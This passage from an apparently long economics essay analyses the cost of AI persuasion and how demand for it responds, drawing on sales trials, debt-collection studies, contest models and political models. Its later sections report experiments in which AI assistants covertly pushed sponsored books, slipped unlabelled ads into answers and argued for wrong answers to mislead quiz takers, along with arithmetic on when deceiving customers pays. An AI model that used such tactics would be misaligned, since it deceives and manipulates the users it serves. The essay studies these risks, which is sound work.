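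It is unclear how much of the 16.3% came from persuasion. Someone who asks whether a charger fits a European socket needs information, and a correct answer may be enough to make the sale. The retailer withheld the transcripts for privacy reasons, so the researchers couldn't separate persuasion from information. Reassuringly, customers who used the chatbot did not return more goods or leave worse ratings. But a company buying the chatbot would pay the same for the extra sales whether they came from persuasion or information.

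### The Javo trial

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. It tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. He states that he does not claim any independent statistical review or registration of the study.

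The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see Javo, no agent, or an otherwise identical agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the company's own staff instead. Both AI agents introduced themselves as AI.

Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff. A conversation with Javo cost $0.06, or 1.8% of the $3.40 cost of a conversation with a staff member.

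With $40 of profit per sale, Javo's extra 0.06 points of conversion would be worth about 2 cents per conversation, while the saving on staff would be worth $3.34. Almost all of the gain from replacing people therefore comes from lower costs. The 0.06 points could easily be due to chance, and within the margin of error, Javo could convert 5% fewer customers than staff do, a drop of 0.56 points. Even then, the lost sales would outweigh the savings only if the profit per sale were above about $600, as it might be for a luxury holiday.

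The comparison with staff is a little less reliable because visitors chose whether to start a chat. About 8% started one when the site offered them Javo and just under 6% when it offered them a person, so the shoppers who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff.

The 10.0% increase is also hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment. If the 8% of visitors who wrote to Javo spent 16.3% more as a result, like the shoppers studied by Fang and colleagues, they would have to account for about 61% of the sites' revenue to raise the total by 10%. People who ask questions probably do buy more than those who don't, but 61% is a lot for 8% of visitors. Javo may be much better at selling than a chatbot from 2023, or the trial may overstate its effect.

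Odder still, the GPT-5.2 agent apparently earned the sites about 6% less revenue per visitor than having no agent at all. Javo brought in 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, and 1.100 divided by 1.169 is 0.941. The margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero, but the result is strange because GPT-5.2 is much more advanced than the model that raised sales in 2023.

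The paper also gives two different limits, 10% and 7%, for how far Javo could fall short of human staff and still count as equally good, which suggests carelessness. Javo passes both, so the conclusion doesn't change. Still, the 10.0% result is a reason for a buyer to run a trial on its own site, not a forecast. The cost figures are easier to believe, because other companies can check what a short chat with a language model costs.

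### When people did better

A Chinese consumer lender got much worse results from AI debt collectors than from human ones. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment, using data from 2021 to 2023. If a borrower owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less, AI callers kept the case almost indefinitely, while larger debts went to human callers by the sixth day. Debts just below and just above the limit were otherwise very similar, which made it simple to compare AI and human callers.

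After a month, the AI had collected nine percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had, and after a year the gap was still about five points. These figures discount money that came in late. The human callers phoned more often in the first few weeks, which could explain part of the early gap.

The lender also ran a randomised experiment with larger debts. AI callers handled half of the cases for the first few days before people took over, and people handled the other half from the start. The AI was 12 points behind by the fifth day. People then recovered most of the shortfall, but a gap of 0.8 points remained after a month and hardly closed over the following eleven months. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also one to two points more likely to be late on each of the next twelve monthly payments.

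The simple formula leaves out this kind of later damage. The researchers subtracted callers' pay from the amounts collected to see whether the AI's lower cost made up for its poor performance. It did for small debts, where the AI roughly matched human callers after about eight months. When the researchers gave larger debts more weight, human callers were still ahead after a year. As with Javo, a cheap persuader is a safer choice when little money depends on each conversation.

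The AI callers were primitive by current standards. They followed scripts, spoke in an obviously synthetic voice and couldn't cope with a borrower who simply complained. A modern system would surely handle the conversation better. But Choi and colleagues found that borrowers were less likely to promise the AI that they would pay, and less likely to keep a promise they had made to it. If people don't feel they owe a machine anything, better conversation may not be enough to close the gap with human callers. The AI callers improved during the study, but there was no sign that this reduced the lasting damage they did.

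Two other field experiments suggest the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that AI agents at a loan-collection firm brought in 49% to 94% more than human staff when they took a positive tone with borrowers who were slightly late and a negative tone with those who were repeatedly late. When instructed to use the wrong tone, the agents did worse than human staff because they stuck to it. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, because the agents did not disclose that they were AI, and borrowers who think they are talking to a person may feel just as bound by a promise.

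### Attention and reach

Simon accepts that AI is good at persuading people who sit down and talk to it. He cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute and others in which conversations with 19 models moved the views of more than 42,000 British participants by about ten points out of 100. The conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages. But he considers scarce attention a bigger obstacle than a lack of persuasive skill, and the difficulty of changing existing views the biggest of the three.

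The donation experiment supports his point about attention. Participants earned about £12 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £2, and the AI raised 21.3 pence per participant. Donations were limited to £1, so they could not have covered the £2, but a charity that had to pay strangers to listen would also lose money unless it could get much larger gifts.

Fang and colleagues also tested AI where attention was scarce, in notifications the retailer sent to shoppers' phones. AI-written messages raised sales by an estimated tenth of a cent or so per recipient over messages written by staff, and the gain could have been zero. The chatbot's gain of $0.274 was about 270 times as large. The comparison isn't exact, because the chatbot's baseline was no service at all, but people who ask a question are clearly a much better audience than people who are sent a notification.

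The retailer also had trouble with its advertisements on Google, where AI-written titles got fewer views and clicks than the sellers' own titles. Fang and colleagues suggest that the AI left out words that shoppers search for, and that Google's system may have ranked its titles lower. Even a persuasive advert can reach few people if another company's software ranks it low.

Simon's other claim, about changing views that people already hold, fits the results less well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. That is a large shift for a 15-minute typed conversation. But the average effect had mostly disappeared within ten months, so Simon may still be right about lasting change.

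The persuasion rate helps to show how reach and persuasiveness combine. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 2% of them have a proper conversation with its AI, and 80% of those are not yet supporters. With a persuasion rate of 10%, the campaign gains:

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 160 votes

The campaign gains few votes overall because 98,000 people never reply. But a 50% better persuader would still bring in 50% more votes, as would a 50% better response rate. If anything, a campaign that has spent a lot to reach someone has more reason to want a better persuader.

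Attention is also much harder for some buyers to get than for others. Campaigns and doorstep fundraisers have to interrupt people, whereas a shop's visitors have come to look at its goods and a lender already has its borrowers' phone numbers. Simon's argument is therefore strongest for political persuasion of strangers and weaker for commerce, where most of the money is. It is weakest for companies whose general-purpose chatbots people already consult every day, sometimes about politics, without being paid to.

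## What happens to spending when persuasion gets cheap

American employers pay about $770 billion a year in wages for persuasion. If AI could do all of this work for 2% of the cost, and the amount of persuasion stayed the same, spending would fall to about $15 billion. If the low price attracted enough new uses, spending could instead rise well above $770 billion.

### Why persuasion has been expensive

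*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats persuasion as a search problem. A persuader has a list of facts and wants an audience to think a claim is, say, at least 90% likely. The persuader can leave facts out but can't invent any. The problem is to work out whether any selection of the facts would be convincing enough.

This is difficult because the effect of one fact depends on the others. Suppose a prosecutor can show that the defendant was outside a burgled shop at midnight. That looks bad until the jury hears that the defendant works nights next door, and it looks bad again if the defendant had called in sick that evening. So the prosecutor can't score each fact separately and present the highest-scoring ones. With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, which a computer testing a million a second could get through in 18 minutes, but with 60 facts it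 would need more than 36,000 years.

Wojtowicz proves that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given selection works is quick, because it only requires combining the facts and calculating a probability. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no method can quickly find a successful selection in every case. Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why arguments that use only public information persuade people. They could have put the argument together themselves, but it would have taken too long.

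His theorem is true, but his proof has a gap. He translates exact cover, a puzzle known to be hard, into a persuasion problem. In exact cover, the solver has to choose groups that together include every item exactly once. His translation allows some overlapping groups that the puzzle forbids, and in the persuasion problems it produces, presenting every fact works if anything does, so no search is necessary. A different translation avoids this. Suppose each fact rules out some innocent explanations but also one of the ways the claim could be true. The persuader then has to rule out all the innocent explanations using only a few facts, which is the set cover problem and is also NP-complete.

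The theorem is about the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is often easy. A hotel with 500 guest reviews can quote the best ten. The theorem therefore explains the cost of a complicated lawsuit better than the cost of a shop assistant, whose wages mostly pay for time with customers.

It also applies to both people and machines. AI can try more selections for the same money, but it can't make the hardest cases easy, so the price of a routine sales pitch will probably fall further than the price of a difficult legal argument. In ordinary conversation, a persuader may not need to select carefully. The AI tested by Hackenburg and colleagues made far more factual claims than the coached debaters and still beat them.

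### How spending responds to price

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% price cut raises the amount they buy by about 0.5%. For large changes, if the elasticity stays constant:

new volume = old volume × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on 200,000 sales conversations at $5 each, and AI lowers the price to 10 cents. That is 2% of the old price, close to the ratio Tannenbaum reported for Javo and human staff.

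| Elasticity | Conversations a year | Change in volume | Spending a year | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 million | × 7 | $141,000 | × 0.14 |
| 1 | 10 million | × 50 | $1 million | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 71 million | × 354 | $7.1 million | × 7 |

Under the middle guess about what AI can do, it could do persuasion work that earns $231 billion in wages. After the same price cut, spending on that work would be $33 billion if the elasticity is 0.5 and $1.6 trillion if it is 1.5. The elasticity therefore affects the spending estimate more than any disagreement about persuasion weights does.

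Nobody seems to have measured the price elasticity of demand for AI persuasion, but economists have estimated it for advertising. Silk, Klein and Berndt (2001), in *Intermedia Substitutability and Market Demand by National Advertisers*, review estimates of 0.17 for all American advertising, 0.73 for network television and 0.8 for newspapers. (Economists usually write these with a minus sign, because demand falls when the price rises.) The main estimates above 1 in their review are 2.1 for radio and 4.3 for television slots in large regional markets. Their own analysis of eight media from 1960 to 1994 found elasticities below 1 for all eight.

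With an elasticity of 0.17, a 98% price cut would double the volume, and spending would fall to 4% of its old level. With an elasticity of 0.8, volume would rise 23-fold and spending would fall by about half. These results suggest that cheap persuasion would save buyers money, but they are a weak guide to AI. The elasticities measure demand for airtime and newspaper space, not for conversations, and the price of a television slot didn't fall by 98% in those years.

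Silk and colleagues also give two reasons why demand for advertising might be insensitive to price. Companies have few close substitutes for a given medium, and advertising is a small part of their costs. Among the 200 industries that advertised most in 1994, the median industry spent 2.4% of its sales revenue on advertising. The lack of substitutes is a weaker reason for AI, because a chat with a machine is a fairly close substitute for a chat with a person. Demand for AI persuasion could therefore be much more sensitive to price than demand for persuasion as a whole.

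The arrival of internet advertising offers limited evidence on how spending changes when persuasion gets cheaper. Silk and Berndt (2020), in *Aggregate Advertising Expenditure in the U.S. Economy*, found that a 1% rise in American GDP went with a rise in advertising spending of about 1.4% until the late 1990s and about 1.9% after that. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from lower prices, because official price data for digital ads begin only in 2010.

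Demand can also be estimated from how well advertising works. Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025) combined 538 estimates, corrected them for publication bias and other problems, and found that 1% more advertising raises a brand's sales by 0.03% in the long run. The short-run effect was only 0.0008%, compared with 0.12% in an earlier review, *New and Enduring Empirical Generalizations on Advertising Elasticity* (2011). If the long-run figure held at every volume of advertising, a brand would maximize profit by spending 3% of its gross profit on ads, whatever they cost. The price elasticity of demand for ads would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.03), or 1.03. After a 98% price cut, the brand would buy 56 times as many ads and spend 13% more.

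So buyers may respond to a price cut even when ads hardly work. But the calculation is unrealistic at such volumes, because people won't look at 56 times as many ads. It also assumes that rivals do nothing, though they would get the same discount.

### Rivals who cancel each other out

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009) argue in *Persuasion as a Contest* that ordinary production is a poor model for persuasion, because much of the effort goes into defeating an opponent's. Their main example is a trial. The plaintiff and the defendant each spend money to gather evidence, and the court revises its opinion based on the relative strength of that evidence. The court takes the evidence at face value and doesn't consider how much each side spent to get it. Under certain assumptions, each side's chance of winning then equals its share of the total effort.

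They take spending as given, but their formula can also show how much rivals would choose to spend. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. One sends x messages and the other sends y, and each message costs c. The first rival's expected profit is:

V × x ÷ (x + y) − c × x

It keeps adding messages until the next one brings in exactly what it costs:

V × y ÷ (x + y)² = c

Equal rivals send the same number of messages, so y = x, and the equation becomes V ÷ (4x) = c. Each side sends V ÷ (4c) messages and spends V ÷ 4. The cost of a message affects how many they send but not how much they spend.

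In a simple example, two furniture shops compete for an order that would bring in $1,000 of profit. At $5 a message, each shop sends 50 messages and spends $250. At 10 cents, each sends 2,500 and still spends $250. Each shop wins half the time in both cases, so neither gains from the cheaper technology, and the customer gets 5,000 messages instead of 100. Both shops would be better off if they agreed to send fewer, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

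The elasticity here is exactly 1, though for a different reason than in the table. This result applies best where the prize is fixed, as in an election or a lawsuit. In sales the prize is only partly fixed, since a good sales assistant can also find a customer who would otherwise have bought nothing.

Spending can rise if cheap messages attract more competitors. Going from two equal rivals to ten raises total spending from 50% of the prize to 90%. Spending can also rise if AI makes extra messages more decisive. If each side's chance of winning depends on its number of messages raised to the power 1.5, each of two rivals spends 37.5% of the prize instead of 25%. Making persuasion better can therefore affect spending quite differently from making it cheaper.

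### Unequal rivals and limited attention

The result is very different if only one shop has the AI. Under the same formula, that shop wins 98% of the time, and each side spends only about $19. The shop with the AI sends 192 messages, while its rival sends about four because it has little reason to spend money on a contest it will almost certainly lose. Total spending falls by 92%, and nearly all of the gain goes to the shop with the AI.

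Spending also falls if extra messages soon stop having much effect. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, analyse contests in which spending more improves a side's chance of finding good evidence, with diminishing returns, and some of the audience may stay loyal regardless of spending. If one of their example formulas describes the effect of messages, and both sides already send many, a 98% price cut raises the volume only about sevenfold, so spending falls to about 14% of its earlier level, as it did at an elasticity of 0.5. But they also find that total spending can rise when both sides have more convincing evidence, and that the side with weaker evidence sometimes has more reason to spend.

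Persuaders have to pay to get people's attention as well as to talk to them. Suppose it costs $2 to get someone into a conversation and $5 to pay the person who talks to them. If AI lowers the second cost to 10 cents, the total falls from $7 to $2.10. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, volume then rises about sixfold, whereas it would rise 354-fold if the total cost fell by the same proportion as the cost of talking. If every advertiser now wants more conversations, the $2 will probably go up, and much of the saving will go to the companies that control access to the audience.

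More messages can also make each one less useful to recipients. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which AI content makes good material harder to find. If this congestion is severe enough, making AI content cheaper lowers total welfare, even though buyers pay less. Theory alone can't settle whether the congestion is that severe.

### Audiences who stop listening

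A tailored job application used to show that the applicant had made an effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this signal on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs such as building a website. Before language models became common, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the asking price by $26. This was a large effect, since most of the bids they studied were for jobs worth between $30 and $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

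Galdin and Silbert then used the older data to simulate a market in which written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing.

Making messages easier to write can also hurt the sender. In a worked example in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), a professor recommends students to an employer, and AI reduces the effort of writing a strong letter by three-quarters. The employer responds by considering strong letters one time in six instead of two in three. The professor is worse off than without the AI, but can't credibly promise not to use it.

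This outcome isn't inevitable. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) presents a model in which weak senders benefit from AI first, which can make them impossible to tell apart from strong ones. Strong senders recover some of their advantage once they adopt AI too.

These results apply to messages that persuade by showing effort, such as a handwritten thank-you note to a donor. An argument about rent control doesn't become less persuasive because it took little effort to write, or apparently because it is labeled as AI-written. So audiences may ignore AI-written thank-you notes but still listen to AI-written arguments. If so, charities will have more reason to pay for visits and phone calls from real people, and some human persuasion could become more valuable.

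### Cheaper persuasion in politics

Cheaper persuasion can also change what a buyer tries to achieve. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to change public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. In one version of the model, the cost rises with the square of the shift, so shifting opinion by ten percentage points costs four times as much as shifting it by five.

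Suppose the elite would pay to shift public opinion by at most five points to pass a particular policy. If persuasion becomes 98% cheaper, it could shift opinion by up to 35 points for the same money. It could then overturn a 60–40 majority against the policy, which it previously had to accept. The most it would spend stays the same, because it won't pay more than the policy is worth to it.

Kunievsky's main result is that a single elite never moves opinion further from an even split, because it doesn't know which policy it will want next year. If 80% of the public supports tariffs, a government that decides to abolish them has to change the minds of 30% of the public. If support is at 50%, it hardly has to change anyone's mind. An evenly divided public therefore makes it easier for the elite to change policy later, and cheaper persuasion lets it reach an even split faster.

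When two opposed elites take turns in power, cheaper persuasion can lead them either to keep the public evenly divided or to build a large majority. An evenly divided public is easy for either side to win over, including the rival. If the next government can afford to move opinion by only five points, the current one may try to build a majority of 55% or more, which its rival can't afford to overturn. As persuasion gets cheaper, a safe majority has to be larger, and eventually no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's simulations, both elites go back to keeping the public evenly divided when persuasion costs are very low.

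The model shows that cheap persuasion can change political goals, but it isn't a forecast. It assumes that the opposition can't campaign while it is out of power, and that opinions stay where the government puts them until somebody pays to move them again. The second assumption looks doubtful, because in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had disappeared within ten months. An even split would be much less attractive as insurance if the government had to keep paying to maintain it.

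### Who gains from cheap persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals, but could also concentrate influence among the wealthy organisations best able to use it or the companies that supply the AI. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether AI lowers the cost of getting people's attention or only the cost of writing messages.

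Suppose a large charity has $1 million to spend on conversations with donors and a small one has $10,000. At $5 a conversation, the large charity can afford 200,000 conversations and the small one 2,000. At 10 cents, they can afford 10 million and 100,000. The ratio is still 100 to 1, so if donations depend only on each charity's share of the conversations, the lower price doesn't help the small charity catch up.

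But if there are only 100,000 donors, and each will have only one conversation with each charity, the small charity goes from reaching 2% of donors to reaching all of them. The large charity could already reach them all, so its extra conversations are useless. Cheap persuasion then helps the small charity a great deal, as long as contacting donors is free. If both have to bid for space in a social media feed, the large charity can outbid the small one and regain most of the advantage its money gave it.

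Rich organisations have another advantage if audiences don't allow for how much each side can spend on evidence. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out in *Contested Persuasion* that an official can judge a dispute honestly on the evidence and still favour the richer side, because it could afford to produce more. An AI that researches and drafts submissions would help a residents' group more than a property developer that already employs lawyers, but only if the developer doesn't use its savings to submit ten times as much.

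The public might gain too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave people better informed because it contains so much information, but that this depends on how accurate the information is and whether it replaces something better or worse. A voter who talks to a fairly accurate chatbot instead of reading a misleading leaflet may well be better off.

The companies that supply AI could gain influence even if every campaign can afford it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The furniture shop example shows how valuable that control could be. Each shop makes an expected profit of $250 if both have AI, but if only one has it, that shop makes about $961 and the other makes less than a dollar. A company that controlled the only such AI could charge each shop up to about $250, or get nearly twice the combined $500 by auctioning exclusive access.

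In *Import AI 462*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks whether society should let the market alone decide who gets persuasive AI. He worries that leaving it to the market would make advertising far more effective, with possible harm to others, but that reserving the technology for governments could help authoritarian regimes stay in power. Competition between suppliers would avoid the worst version of either problem, because a shop or campaign that one company turns away could go to another. Hackenburg and colleagues used models from four companies, so no supplier has a monopoly at present. But competition doesn't help a cause that every supplier refuses to argue for. Its supporters would have to rely on human canvassers, who cost much more than the few cents a conversation their opponents would pay for AI.

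## When demand for persuasion rewards manipulation

A shop that buys sales conversations at ten cents each wants sales, and it may not mind how its AI gets them. Whether it has a financial reason to mind depends on what happens after customers discover that the AI misled them. Manipulation pays when it brings in more than the deployer later loses:

gain from misleading = extra profit from misled customers − refunds − profit lost when customers leave − expected penalties

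The furniture shop took $30,000 by selling 300 stain warranties that cover nothing. Suppose a fifth of the buyers find out. The shop refunds all 60, which costs $6,000. Half of those buyers never come back, which loses the shop another $12,000 at $400 of profit each. It also faces a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, an expected cost of $5,000. The shop still gains $7,000 by lying. But if 30% of buyers find out, refunds cost $9,000, lost business costs $18,000, and lying leaves the shop $2,000 worse off. The shop breaks even when about 28% find out.

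### What raises or lowers the gain

Lying adds the most profit when the product can't sell on its merits. But a deployer that is paid a fee for recommending one brand is tempted to lie even when all the brands are decent, because it earns nothing if the customer picks another.

Refunds depend on whether customers find out in time that something is wrong with what they bought. Someone who orders a blue lamp and receives a green one knows the day it arrives. Someone with a worthless stain warranty won't find out until they spill wine on the sofa, perhaps years later. People who buy a useless vitamin supplement may never find out, because they can't know how they would have felt without it.

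Losing a customer matters more to a supermarket than to a roofer who visits each house once. The risk of losing customers also depends on whether they have anywhere else to go and whom they blame. A shopper who gets bad advice from an assistant might blame the shop, the brand or the company that made the AI.

AI could raise or lower the expected penalty for manipulation. A chat leaves a written record, which a salesperson's spoken promise usually doesn't, so a regulator who looks can find proof. But an assistant can mislead each customer in a slightly different way, which leaves no single false advertisement for a rival to complain about. AI conversations also cost so little that a seller can mislead many more people, which weakens any fine that doesn't grow with the number of victims. If a retailer's AI sold a worthless warranty to 300,000 people, the retailer would take in $30 million,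 and a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine would cost it only $5,000 on average.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models an online platform that knows which products have flaws that users will be slow to notice. The platform recommends one product at a time to a user and sets its price. Each product is either good or bad, and a user who keeps buying a bad one usually gets bad news about it eventually. But some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their flaws stay hidden for a while. The paper's examples include mobile games such as *Candy Crush* and *FarmVille*, which draw players in with attractive graphics and often let them win early on.

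Users in the model know that glossy products exist, and they revise their opinions correctly as they gain experience. Their one mistake is failing to realise that the platform can identify glossy products from data on similar customers.

A small example shows why this mistake can be expensive. Suppose a good app is worth $10 a month to a user and a bad one is worth nothing. The user thinks that each of two apps has a 50% chance of being good, and that half of all bad apps are glossy. The platform charges what the user thinks an app is worth, so either app starts at $5 a month. The platform knows that app A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that app B isn't glossy. This raises the chance that B is good to:

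0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

An honest adviser would recommend B. But if A's gloss never wears off, the user never hears anything bad about A, grows more confident every month and eventually pays almost $6.67 a month for a worthless app. If the platform recommends B, the user has a one-in-three chance of discovering that B is bad and stopping payment, and the platform then has to start again with A at $5. The platform therefore makes more money by recommending A first.

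If the gloss wears off within days, the platform does better with B, because A is certain to disappoint and B probably won't. The user is then better off than with a platform that picks without knowing about gloss. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform's extra knowledge always raises its profits, but helps users when gloss fades quickly and harms them when it lasts.

A wider choice of apps can make the harm worse. In the example, a quarter of apps are glossy, so a platform with two apps has a 44% chance of having at least one glossy app to push, and a platform with ten has a 94% chance. Acemoglu and colleagues show that each additional product makes users worse off when gloss lasts, the platform already has enough products, and users have similar opinions of all of them.

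In the model, a product's gloss, or false appeal, is fixed, but a conversational assistant may be able to add to it. For example, it can talk about a vacuum cleaner's suction and never mention that the battery fades after a year. If the customer has 30 days to return the vacuum, the false appeal only has to last longer than that.

The results depend on users not suspecting manipulation. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated every surprising recommendation as a trick, the platform couldn't use its knowledge. That would protect users from app A, but they would lose any good advice the platform could have given them. The model has only one platform. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the work for the Brookings Institution, calls it unclear whether several competing platforms would manipulate users less.

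### What it costs to hide the sales pitch

Shoppers in the model never talk to the platform, but in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers chose from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles by chatting with an assistant that ran on one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the catalogue to be sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

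The table shows how many readers chose a sponsored book and the average detection score across all readers. A reader's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
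| Chat with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with an AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with an AI told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat made little difference unless the researchers told the AI to persuade. The five models were about equally persuasive. The labels and warning lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

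The assistants wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about others, and often matched the sponsored ones to the reader's tastes. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. These tactics were better predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book than enthusiastic praise was, but nearly all sponsored books were praised, so the effect of praise is hard to detect. The assistants rarely fabricated claims. But sponsorship was random, so the extra caveats about other books can't have reflected real differences in quality. A reader who took them for impartial advice was misled, even if each caveat was true.

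An assistant that hid its intent sold less because it did less persuading. It personalised its pitch about half as much, and the difference in length between descriptions shrank from 67 words to 29. Such differences statistically account for more than 90% of the gap between open and hidden persuasion.

Concealment reduced sponsored sales by 20.5 per 100 readers and reduced the number of readers who noticed any bias by 7.7, from 22.3 to 14.6. Dividing 20.5 by 7.7 gives about 2.7, so hiding the pitch increases the shop's profit only if each reader who notices costs the shop more than 2.7 times what it earns from a sponsored sale. If a sponsor pays $1 a sale, the threshold is $2.70. If only one in ten of the readers who notice would stop using the shop, each lost customer has to be worth more than $27.

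A bookshop with loyal customers might well lose more than that, while a seller who will never see the customer again has no reason to give up 20 sales. So repeat business usually encourages honesty, but it can also give a shop a reason to hide what it is doing. Labelling seems the better choice for such a shop, since the labelled assistant outsold the secretive one by 14.8 points and had much less to hide.

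Some resentment remained even with labels. At the end, the researchers told readers which books were sponsored and let them choose again between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen labels and a warning. About a third of readers had initially wanted to keep their book, so roughly one in seven of those readers changed their minds. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

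These readers had little at stake. They weren't spending their own money, they shopped only once, and a disappointing novel is easy to put down. People choosing a mortgage might check the assistant's advice more carefully. But a real sponsor would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could make persuasion more effective than it was with random sponsorship.

### Advertisements inside answers

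People also use chatbots when they aren't shopping and may not be on guard against advertising. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that guessed each user's interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic and worked it into the answer. The 179 participants used it for everyday tasks. Some saw no ads, some unlabelled ads, and some ads with a "Sponsored" notice.

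About half of the participants who were shown the notice didn't see it. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the better of the two models tested, participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook the product links for references. One participant who asked for help with a cover letter got a passage about making classroom materials with Canva, a design tool that the chatbot was advertising.

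Once participants learned about the ads, many called them manipulative or intrusive. Each version of the chatbot had only about 30 users, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The study also measured opinions instead of purchases, and the chatbot advertised nearly eight times per conversation, probably far more often than a commercial one would.

Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, also report that the ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, although many users preferred the answers with ads. A deployer that watches only satisfaction scores could therefore conclude that hidden ads improve its product, and it would not suffer from lost trust until users discovered the ads.

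Tang and Shin note that OpenAI has promised not to let ads change ChatGPT's replies. But users can't easily check this. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes rampant speculation among people who believe they have already seen paid placements in ChatGPT's answers. If users suspect honest and dishonest chatbots equally, a company earns less from keeping its chatbot honest.

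### Whether lies persuade as well as the truth

A deployer gains from lies only if people believe them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers followed their advice.

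The last column of the table gives DellaVigna and Gentzkow's persuasion rate, counting only people who would otherwise have been wrong (for honest persuasion) or right (for deception).

| Condition | Correct answers | Change (points) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the quiz alone | 70.2% | | |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 | 41% |
| A person argues for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 | 26% |
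| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 | 22% |
| A person argues for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 | 11% |

By this measure, Claude's lies worked about half as well as its honest arguments. But the lies changed more answers overall, because there were many more people to mislead than to correct. Most people knew the right answer or leaned towards it. A seller whose product most people would rightly refuse is in the same position. Even if its lies convince only one in five of those people, that can still be a lot of buyers.

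Claude was also almost twice as good as the human persuaders at misleading people, even though the humans had a financial incentive to try hard. This may be because Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which were correlated with higher compliance. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 lowered people's accuracy by 17.5 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 8.3 points when it argued for right ones.

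People trusted Claude somewhat less after it lied to them. Among those who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, the rate of following its advice fell from 72.6% before this happened to 60.5% afterwards. Human persuaders lost almost no trust in the same situation. This part of the study wasn't randomised, so some of the fall may have other causes, but it gives some reason to hope that customers will punish dishonest AI.

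The punishment was mild, however. A 12-point drop in compliance means that an assistant makes about one fewer sale for every eight later attempts. If a lie wins one extra sale for each customer who detects it, the deployer loses sales overall only if that customer returns more than eight times. The quiz takers also had more reason to be suspicious than most shoppers, because the researchers had told them that their partner's advice might not be helpful.

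### How training carries the incentive into the model

If developers train a model on whatever wins sales, it may start to misdescribe products even when nobody at the company has decided to mislead customers.

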